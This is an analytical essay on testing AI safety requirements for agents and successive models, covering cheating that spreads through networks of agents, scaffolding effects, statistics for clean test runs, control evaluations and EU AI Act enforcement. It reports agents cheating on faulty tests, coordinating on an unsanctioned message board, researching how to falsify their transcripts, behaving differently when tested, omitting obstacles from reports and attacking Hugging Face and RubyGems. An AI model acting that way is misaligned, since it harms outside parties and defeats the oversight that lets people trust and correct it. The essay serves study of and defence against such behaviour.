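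Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours without any labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation may not explain all of the cheating, because in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14% of agents to cheat.

Cheating did not always spread. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Early warnings from honest agents also worked well. In one experiment, a single unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, however, 82% cheated despite a warning.

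Cheating on a faulty test is a minor offence, and agents may follow a rule against attacking strangers more strictly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin in real use. The result is still worrying because the model had the same parameters and the same rule in its instructions, and only its teammates' work was different. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a shared channel, though METR's investigation can't isolate the channel's effect as an experiment could.

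### Where safety carries over, and where a scaffold adds to it

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is better evidence that safety training carried over than Claude Sonnet 4.5's avoidance of tools, because Opus 5.5 was evidently willing to act as well as to refuse. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain the result, but cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model that behaves well in one kind of team may not do so in another.

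In the largest study of scaffolds, two of the three tested had little effect on models' safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 evaluations of six models, both directly and inside the scaffolds. One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, and another had several agents work on the answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

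Some of that fall may come from how the models were tested. Splitting the questions removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, and question format alone changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. The averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

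Gringras' results are compatible with those of Cartagena and Teixeira because the two studies measured different things. Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, and gave the models a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, so nothing they did with these tools could hurt anyone. Safety seems to carry over fairly well when the agent's final output is still an answer, but much less reliably when it is an action.

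A scaffold can also make a model safer. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, a reminder to check that each action was authorised raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Gupta and colleagues tested similar instructions on open models. The share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe call fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

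Shen and colleagues added software that stores each safety rule, repeats it when a related task comes up, and checks actions before the agent carries them out. With this software, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in their tests. But the software and instructions around a model can also make it less safe. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools freely, its share of runs without a forbidden call fell to 16%.

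Tested safety therefore carries over in part. How much depends on the model, the scaffold and the task, and nobody can yet predict it from a chat score. Gringras concludes that companies have to test each configuration. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, based on practice at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI. They recommend evaluating a model again inside the workflow that will use it, to find the risks that remain after tests in isolation.

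### What this means for the five views

People who think broad rules are enough can point out that the EU's Code of Practice already tells companies to test models with the scaffolds and tools they expect to be used. The evidence supports that rule and suggests the tests should also include long histories and other agents' work. But it counts against the Code's shortcut for models that are "similarly safe" to an older one, because the same scaffold moved the safety results of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions.

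This evidence most strengthens the case for separate requirements for agents. When Cartagena and Teixeira used software to block forbidden calls, they found no detectable drop in attempts, but leaks of personal data fell in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. A control outside the model gave protection that the model's training hadn't. But such controls only stop actions that someone has programmed them to block. Vaid's agents cheated with tools they had permission to use, and a list of permitted addresses would not have stopped them.

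The findings affect capability thresholds less, since these depend on what a model can do and not on what it tends to do. They do matter for the safeguards that a threshold triggers. A company that uses refusal training as a safeguard would have to show that the training still works in the agents people will run.

The evidence shows that a safety case's claims about an agent's behavior may no longer hold once the agent reads other agents' work. In the server agent's safety case, the developer claimed that the agent tries to reach an unlisted computer in at most one job in 100. Suppose the agent read a shared record showing that another agent's violation had been accepted, and this raised the rate to 20 in 100. The limit on successful attempts would weaken from one job in 100,000 to one in 5,000, even though the network block was as strong as before. The developer would need to state which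 records the agent can read, and provide new evidence whenever the agent gets a new source of other agents' work.

These experiments give those who want to delay or forbid some systems a reason to limit how long an agent works unsupervised. However, Osogami's method of raising the limit one action at a time assumes that a good record so far helps predict the next step. That may be wrong if risk jumps once a conversation is long enough, as Shen and colleagues' results suggest it can. None of the experiments tested the long-term planners that Cohen and colleagues would ban, but they do suggest that evaluators could use a waiting period to run a new model in groups before a company deploys thousands of copies.

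### An experiment that could settle the question

These studies used different models, rules and definitions of failure, so their results don't combine into one estimate. A decisive experiment would keep the rule the same and vary the training and the setting. Researchers would make two versions of each of several base models, one with the developer's usual safety training and one without. Both versions would face the same temptation to break the rule in four settings: in chat, as a single agent with tools, late in a job with hundreds of decisions, and in a team with a shared record. The tasks would not appear in the training data, and a program would judge what each model did, regardless of what it wrote.

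If safety training carries over, the trained version should be safer than the untrained one by a similar margin in every setting, and a model's safety rank in chat should predict its rank in a team. If the margin shrinks sharply outside chat, a test of the model alone can't support a requirement meant for agents. Running every test with and without a good scaffold would show how much of the protection comes from the training and how much from the scaffold. The researchers would also need to record how often each model used its tools and completed legitimate tasks, so that they don't mistake inactivity for safety.

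Testing teams of agents would take the most resources. Agents that read one another's work aren't independent, so a network of 256 agents is closer to one observation of whether cheating spreads than to 256. Vaid's 12 networks were too few to show whether the pattern of connections mattered. Researchers would probably need hundreds of separate teams for each model, and access to versions that developers don't normally release.

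## How a requirement can be tested against agents and stronger models

OpenAI tests how often its models refuse to help with cyberattacks when someone tries to trick them into it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of those requests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, so neither would meet the invented requirement of 99%. But Astra is also far better at attacking networks. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models with their safeguards off, Astra broke into a hardened company network in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Astra helps with fewer harmful requests, but each one it helps with could cause more damage, and we can't tell from the refusal rate which effect is larger.

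A refusal test shows whether a model meets the requirement, but most published evaluations don't test whether the requirement still protects anyone. To find out, researchers would have to compare many systems, measure harm separately from the score, and check whether the systems that pass do less harm than those that fail. For a requirement to last, this must also be true of systems built after it was written. Researchers have tried most of these steps, but apparently never all of them on one requirement.

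### A pass that means the same for every system

The invented requirement has no clear meaning for an agent that nobody has asked to do anything harmful. A version that works for any system might be: "Fewer than one job in 100,000 results in a command from the system, or from any program or agent it starts, reaching a computer whose owner has not agreed to it." This wording applies equally to one agent or a thousand. A chatbot that only writes text passes automatically, so a drafter would need another rule for advice to criminals.

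The drafter must also decide which jobs count. AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, 11 successes in 11 runs, leaves out runs that didn't finish. That is reasonable when testing what a model can do, but in a safety test it could hide the worst cases, because an agent that went off to attack a stranger might never finish its job. So a safety test should count every job that starts. Testers should also report how much legitimate work the agent completes.

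The evidence should come from network records that the agent can't alter. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident did extensive research on how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and that some of their methods worked in trials. On a small scale, Gupta and colleagues had a program check tool calls against forbidden actions, regardless of what the model wrote.

### How many trials are enough

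The server agent's safety case relied on a formula for clean results. If n independent jobs all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is

p ≈ 3/n

Testing for a failure rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 jobs without a failure. The test still works if there are a few failures, but it needs more jobs.

| Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Jobs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
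|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050,000 |

Testers have to choose the number of jobs, n, in advance. If they keep adding jobs until the result looks good, they no longer have 95% confidence in the bound.

Companies can run tests that approach this size. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, in a simulation of how GPT-6 Astra would behave. Even if no task in such a test produced a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about one in 18,000.

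The formula also assumes the jobs are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the testers write 3,000 scenarios and run 100 variations of each, for 300,000 jobs in total. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of jobs by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 300,000 jobs then count as about 27,500 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly one in 9,200.

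A change in the mix of jobs can weaken the result even more. Suppose that 1% of the 300,000 test jobs contained planted instructions, but half the jobs in real use do. The test then included only 3,000 jobs of this dangerous kind, so the bound for them is one in 1,000. The bound for real use as a whole is about one in 2,000, fifty times weaker than the figure the testers reported. The test gives no bound for any kind of job it left out.

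Testing one model also sets no upper bound on the failure rate of a new one. The p in the formula is the failure rate of a particular model in a particular setting, and its successor has a different p. In AISI's tests, for example, no number of failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to break into the hardened network would have set an upper bound on how often GPT-6 Astra would succeed. To apply a result to a new model, a developer needs some further reason to think the two models will behave alike, or a safeguard that works the same way with any model.

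### Changing everything around the model

A rule meant for any system has to hold across many combinations of scaffold, tools, memory and number of agents. Researchers have mostly varied these one at a time. Gringras changed the scaffold, Gupta and colleagues added tools, Shen and colleagues lengthened the history, and Vaid let agents see one another's work. Testing them separately could miss an agent that is safe with a long memory and safe in a team but fails when the two are combined.

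Five scaffolds, four sets of tools, three lengths of memory and three team sizes make 180 combinations. Running 300,000 jobs on each would take 54 million jobs. To run fewer, testers can start with about 20 combinations, enough to include every pair of options at least once, and look for failures in a modest sample of jobs from each. They can then run the full 300,000 jobs on the combination customers use most and on the one that looked worst. They should also include kinds of job the developer didn't train on, since Slutzky and colleagues found that safe behaviour carried over to new tasks less well than ability did.

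Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, makes these tests harder to interpret. The Code of Practice already requires it, but it has no natural stopping point. Testers can prove that a system is able to break in by getting it to do so, but if they fail, other testers with a different scaffold or a larger budget might still succeed. Barnett and Thiergart say that, for harm an AI system might cause on its own, evaluators would need to get close to the "true limit" of its abilities.

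With few runs, chance can also look like progress. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's test networks in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time.

### The same test on successive models

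That network, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with weak defences. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network in all 12 of its runs. By the same reasoning as before, but in reverse, this result puts the model's true success rate above about 78%.

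Several conditions of the test probably made the attack easier. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and one of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons. The software also lacked recent updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, all of which can give an attacker extra ways into a real company. The test is strong evidence of a jump in ability between models that faced the same network, but much weaker evidence of how many real companies a model could break into.

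The version of the running example whose capability threshold is a break-in to a well-defended network allowed testers to spend $10,000. Both Astra models succeeded in every run, at median costs far below that limit, so the requirement now applies to both, as its drafter would want. But the test can't measure any further growth in their ability to break in, because neither can improve on a perfect record. Time and cost still separate them. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A tester who records these figures can keep comparing models after they all succeed, at least for a while.

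A programme for testing the requirement itself would also record a prediction before each new model arrives. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the results, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted by Constantin). That expectation is too vague to score, so forecasters could write down a probability instead. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave GPT-6 Astra a 10% chance of breaking in would score 0.81, and one who gave it 50% would score 0.25.

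For the server agent, the most important thing to predict is whether the network block will still keep the next model away from unlisted computers. Anthropic came close to making this kind of prediction in 2025. According to METR, Anthropic argued in its pilot report on sabotage that the assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. To test this argument, someone would have to repeat the full assessment on the first model within that scope and publish whether the conclusion still held.

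### What forecasts have achieved

Forecasters have done best with broad trends. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes about half the time. It grew steadily enough for years that METR estimated it doubled every seven months. By METR's 2026 update, growth had sped up to about tenfold a year, according to a calculation in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Over two years, the old rate gives an 11-fold increase and the new rate a 100-fold one. A forecaster who relied on the old rate would have been right that models would handle longer tasks, but could have underestimated how much longer by a factor of nine.

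Specific abilities are harder to predict than the trend, partly because long attacks have many steps; The Last Ones has 32. If a model completes each step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability q^32. That is about 3% when q is 90%, and 52% when q is 98%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Real attacks allow retries, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it is a reason for forecasters to track how far each run gets as well as whether it succeeds.

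Even then, progress is uneven. The security company Irregular gave two successive models the same suites of attack challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one suite, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. A forecaster could not have predicted from the older model's nearly equal scores that success on the easy challenges would rise most, or that the hard ones' lead over the medium ones would grow from two points to nine.

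How a model tends to behave is even harder to forecast, because it can get better or worse as ability grows. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the unreleased research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size would have been little help in predicting its behaviour. Data from training might have helped more. OpenAI later found that probing out-of-bounds parts of the system and communicating with other agents without permission had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A developer could plot the rates of such misbehaviour during training to predict how the finished model will act in a test of the requirement.

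The judgement of a company's own staff is a poor substitute for data like this. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting future models' abilities, and that they may have only a few generations of models in which to build one before the models become dangerous. That is a good reason to start recording predictions now, while most mistakes would still do little harm.

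### Models with a flaw the testers planted

Researchers can check whether a test would catch a flaw they fear in models that don't exist yet by training that flaw into a current model and seeing whether testers who don't know what it is can find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues used a similar approach to test methods for eliciting hidden abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability without it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data. This suggests that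 the result of a test could depend on how much access a regulator gives testers.

In the running example, researchers might make 30 versions of the server agent, each with a planted flaw such as treating any address it reads on a web page as authorised. If the test catches all 30, the 3/n bound puts its rate of missing similar flaws below about 10%. If it catches only 15, a clean result for the next model is much weaker evidence than its 300,000 jobs suggest. The method has two weaknesses: planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, and a flawed copy of today's model is no better at hiding its flaw than today's model is, whereas a more capable model might be.

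Another approach, the control evaluation, depends less on the model's intentions. Testers assume that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards and check whether it can. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how Redwood Research, a safety organisation, has people play criminals and propose strategies the model could try. For the server agent, testers would order the model to get past the network block. They could approximate a stronger model by giving today's model advantages, such as full documentation of the block, more computing time and an expert's help. If the block still holds, it has some margin against the next model, although nobody knows how to convert an expert's help into months of AI progress. In the same article, METR's Lawrence Chan warned that these evaluations were still rudimentary and had no common standards.

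### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, a test will underestimate how often it fails in use. This is Cohen and colleagues' greatest fear about agents that plan far ahead, but it could also undermine tests of much weaker systems. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

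The damage to the statistics is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that the model recognises a share r of the tests, never breaks the rule in those, and behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Only n(1 − r) of the jobs then provide any evidence, and the bound after a clean result becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 300,000 jobs count as only 30,000, and the bound rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound. The true bound may be higher than the formula implies, because the tests that are easiest to recognise are probably those with the most obvious temptation, and these are also the most likely to expose a bad model.

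Testers therefore need an estimate of r. They can show the model a mix of records from tests and real jobs and ask it which are tests. If it does no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain a clean result, as long as the model isn't deliberately answering wrong. Building tests from a company's real work, as OpenAI did with its internal Codex tasks, should also make them harder to recognize. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so testers are losing one way of noticing that a model suspects a test.

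### What the Hugging Face incident means for testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of these agents, 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

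In this episode, several assumptions behind the test failed together. The 1,200 runs were not independent, so they counted as far fewer than 1,200 trials in a formula like 3/n. The scores also stopped measuring what one agent could do. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A tester who looked only at each agent's score would have overestimated some agents and underestimated others.

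The agents behaved worse because they knew they were being tested, whereas people usually worry that this knowledge makes agents behave better. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. A test can thus make agents look either better or worse than they would be outside it, and the simple formula for recognised tests covers only one of these cases. Outside a test, with no scorer to satisfy, the same agents might not have attacked anyone. They might equally have gone to similar lengths to satisfy some other measure of success, such as a customer's approval.

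The choice of tasks also contributed. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. This complicates efforts to measure the limits of the strongest models with problems that nobody has solved, because an agent that can't succeed legitimately and has no accepted way to give up has more reason to look for an illegitimate route. A safer test would let agents report that a task seems impossible and give them credit when they are right.

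Drawing out the agents' full ability added to the danger. The agents that drove the incident were using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, which a tester would allow to find the limits of their ability. A test strong enough to support a requirement can therefore need better isolation than the product it is testing, and it also needs someone to stop it. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how significant that was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made another board.

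METR's evidence is also limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the earlier events. But METR could read the agents' transcripts and run its own experiments, which is more access than outsiders usually get after an incident.

### Whether passing predicts fewer incidents

All these tests are proxies for the requirement's goal of fewer break-ins. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's science department (DSIT) and cyber security centre (NCSC), concedes that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real ones. The final step is to compare a system's test results with its record in use.

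Widely used agents would supply enough data. Suppose half the jobs run on versions of the server agent that passed the test and half on versions that narrowly failed. Suppose also that the failing versions cause one incident per 100,000 jobs and the passing versions cause half as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 70 incidents, or about nine million jobs. An agent that does ten million jobs a month would reach that number in under four weeks. This method shouldn't be used for catastrophes, because it would mean waiting for about 70 of them. Researchers would instead have to count minor violations or near misses, and assume that these rise and fall with the serious incidents.

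The comparison could also mislead. Careful customers, who would have had fewer incidents anyway, might choose the versions that passed. The developer could avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar jobs to two versions, provided that both were safe enough to sell. Companies that monitor their agents well will also find more incidents, so a better company can look worse. At OpenAI, agents first posted to a message board on 12 May, but the alert that uncovered the attack came on 19 July, so a count of incidents made in June would have missed it.

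No company seems to have published such a comparison for a safety requirement. In its November progress report, METR (2025) planned regular assessments of the industry that would draw on both real-world impacts and capability tests. These assessments would at least present the two kinds of evidence together.

Researchers can also use past incidents for a quicker check, by applying each version of the requirement to OpenAI's arrangements as they stood on 1 July 2026 and seeing whether those arrangements would have failed. They would not have failed the refusal rule, because nobody had asked for an attack. They would have failed the restated rule if someone had been checking the network records, since agents had already reached the internet without permission in May. But it is easy to write a rule that catches a known incident. OpenAI says it used hindsight from its investigation to make its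 monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so their success on the July records can't show how well they would detect unexpected behaviour in future. A fair check would use incidents that the rule's drafters hadn't seen.

### What would count as outlasting a generation

Suppose a regulator publishes the server agent's requirement and its test procedure in January and changes neither. Forecasters then predict that the next generation's agents will pass, and that those that pass will send stray commands in fewer than one job in 100,000. The new model is much stronger on a separate measure, as GPT-6 Astra was on Zero Energy. It passes with a range of scaffolds, tools, memories and team sizes, and the same test still catches new models with planted flaws. If customers then run three million jobs and no more than 20 lead to a stray command, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just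 below one in 100,000, and the forecasters were right.

That would be good evidence that the requirement had remained effective for one generation of models. If the new model passed the test and incidents rose anyway, the requirement would have stopped being effective, even though every company had obeyed it. If the model failed and its developer kept it off the market, the requirement would have worked in a different way, but nobody would learn whether the test result was right.

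If a requirement holds for one generation of models, that doesn't make it very likely to hold for the next. If each generation counts as a trial, a requirement that has held for ten in a row could still have up to a 26% chance of failing at the eleventh, with 95% confidence. That figure assumes the eleventh generation differs from the tenth in much the same way as the earlier ones differed from each other.

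## Who updates the requirements and what happens when they are broken

When a requirement stops protecting people, someone has to change it before many more models are released. The EU can change its AI rules in several ways, and companies can rewrite their own policies whenever they like. The faster methods mostly let fewer people decide, which also makes it easier for them to weaken a requirement.

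### Ways to revise a requirement

| Method | Who decides | Speed | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council | Months to years | A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Several months | The compute threshold is still 10^25 |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Years | The high-risk standards missed their April 2025 deadline |
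| Code of Practice | Independent experts draft it and the Commission approves it | About nine months for the first version | First review due by summer 2027 |
| Regulator's guidance | The Commission | Weeks to more than a year | Advice on one commitment came over fifteen months after the Code |
| Company policy | The company | Days | Changes in both directions |

The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force, but the amendment that postponed its high-risk duties took about seven months. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The approval came five weeks before the duties for the eight listed areas of use would have begun. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, and the duties for safety components of regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Legislators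 can evidently act quickly to give companies more time, but they would probably be slower to add a duty, because affected companies would have reason to resist it.

Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The high-risk duties are broad, and companies expected the details to come from standards that the Commission had asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish by April 2025. It is reasonable to hold off enforcing a duty until companies have been told how to meet it. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, it will fall about 11-fold during the 16 months of the first postponement. Standards that experts began drafting before agents were common may be out of date by the time companies have to follow them. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that the industry's large role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents.

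The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power in the law itself. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend by another three. This works well for updating a number that goes out of date, but it doesn't settle disagreements about whether to raise or lower it. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to update the threshold because they expected it to cover too many models. Their statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, but they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Algorithms have since improved, leading to the opposite worry that capable models will fall below the threshold.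 Both can be true at once, in which case no single compute figure would be right. The drafters also suggested considering thresholds based on capability.

They recommended reviewing and updating the Code itself on a regular schedule, "such as every 2 years", so that providers would know when to expect changes. Two years is a long time in this field. A model first completed AISI's small, weakly defended test network only eight months before the announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest one. Between reviews, the Code depends on its "state of the art" wording and the Commission's guidance to stay current.

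### Rules that depend on the technology of the moment

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that legislators don't yet know enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. His main example is the AI Act, whose drafters first concentrated on deployed systems. When powerful general-purpose models arrived, legislators added a compute threshold and duties that apply before release. Developers then began to improve models by using more computing power when running them and by updating them often, and the Code had to adjust the rules again. Leicht thinks even the choice between regulating models, systems or laboratories depends on which kind of AI turns out to matter.

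He doubts anyone can foresee these changes. The same chips can serve many purposes, so public information about who owned them wouldn't have revealed the shift to reasoning models. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to observe, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in ability.

Leicht supports rules that apply to any technology, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluations, but thinks they are too modest for the size of the problem. He is more sceptical of if-then rules. A condition that relies on an expert panel would leave companies unsure of their duties, while a precise test would give them a reason to train for it or score badly on purpose. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

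The political objection has probably weakened since Leicht wrote in mid-2025. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that, according to voter surveys, concerns about AI and data centres helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The measurement objection is still strong, since two models have already reached the top of AISI's hardest network test. Leicht's argument is a good reason to keep test methods and compute figures out of statutes, where they are hard to change, but a weaker reason to delay duties on incidents, which depend less on how a system works. Even those duties can be unclear, as the first months of EU enforcement showed.

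### The first enforcement of the AI Act's rules for models

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

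The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The safety chapter's drafters had asked for a whistleblower channel a year earlier. The channel for downstream firms could help with the many-hands problem, because the builder of the server agent can now tell the Office if the model's provider withholds information the builder needs.

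The first known gap in reporting concerned RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the site suspended new registrations for four days from 12 May 2026 and removed more than 500 malicious files. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been involved and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw, and that the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

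A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face, but not an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty narrowly. Four days without new registrations is a small harm for a law on systemic risk, but a regulator that learned about RubyGems in May might have asked about OpenAI's isolation measures before July. A good reporting rule would therefore also cover escapes that did little damage, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.

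In the autumn, the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily provided documents about their incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is a good sign for keeping requirements current, because it concerns whether a safeguard still works on newer models.

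The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales, so a company with sales of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. So far it has issued no fine or order in these cases.

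Enforcement is difficult partly because of limited capacity. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, along with politicians and researchers, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Gardhouse and colleagues add that agents make it less clear how responsibility is divided between the AI Office and the national authorities that share enforcement. If the server agent attacked a stranger, the cause might be the model, the scaffold or both, and each authority could wait for the other to investigate.

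### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

An unreleased OpenAI research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so on a narrow reading the Act doesn't cover the attack. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" built around ideas such as "placing on the market" (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition may not fit the attack, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated.

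The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that a provider's duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company policies, quotes the Commission guidelines behind this view. Under them, anything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". If OpenAI built its research model from the same run as a product it sells in the EU, the Commission could treat the two as one model. The breach would then be a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is how the people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible case.

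The broad reading is persuasive for an experimental version of a model already on sale, because otherwise a provider could remove a product's safeguards in the laboratory and escape its duties until the experiment ended. It is much less persuasive for a model from a new pretraining run. If the Act covers that model's development only because the company later sells it, nobody can tell during a test whether the duties apply. A company could also avoid them by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. The guidelines only set out the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

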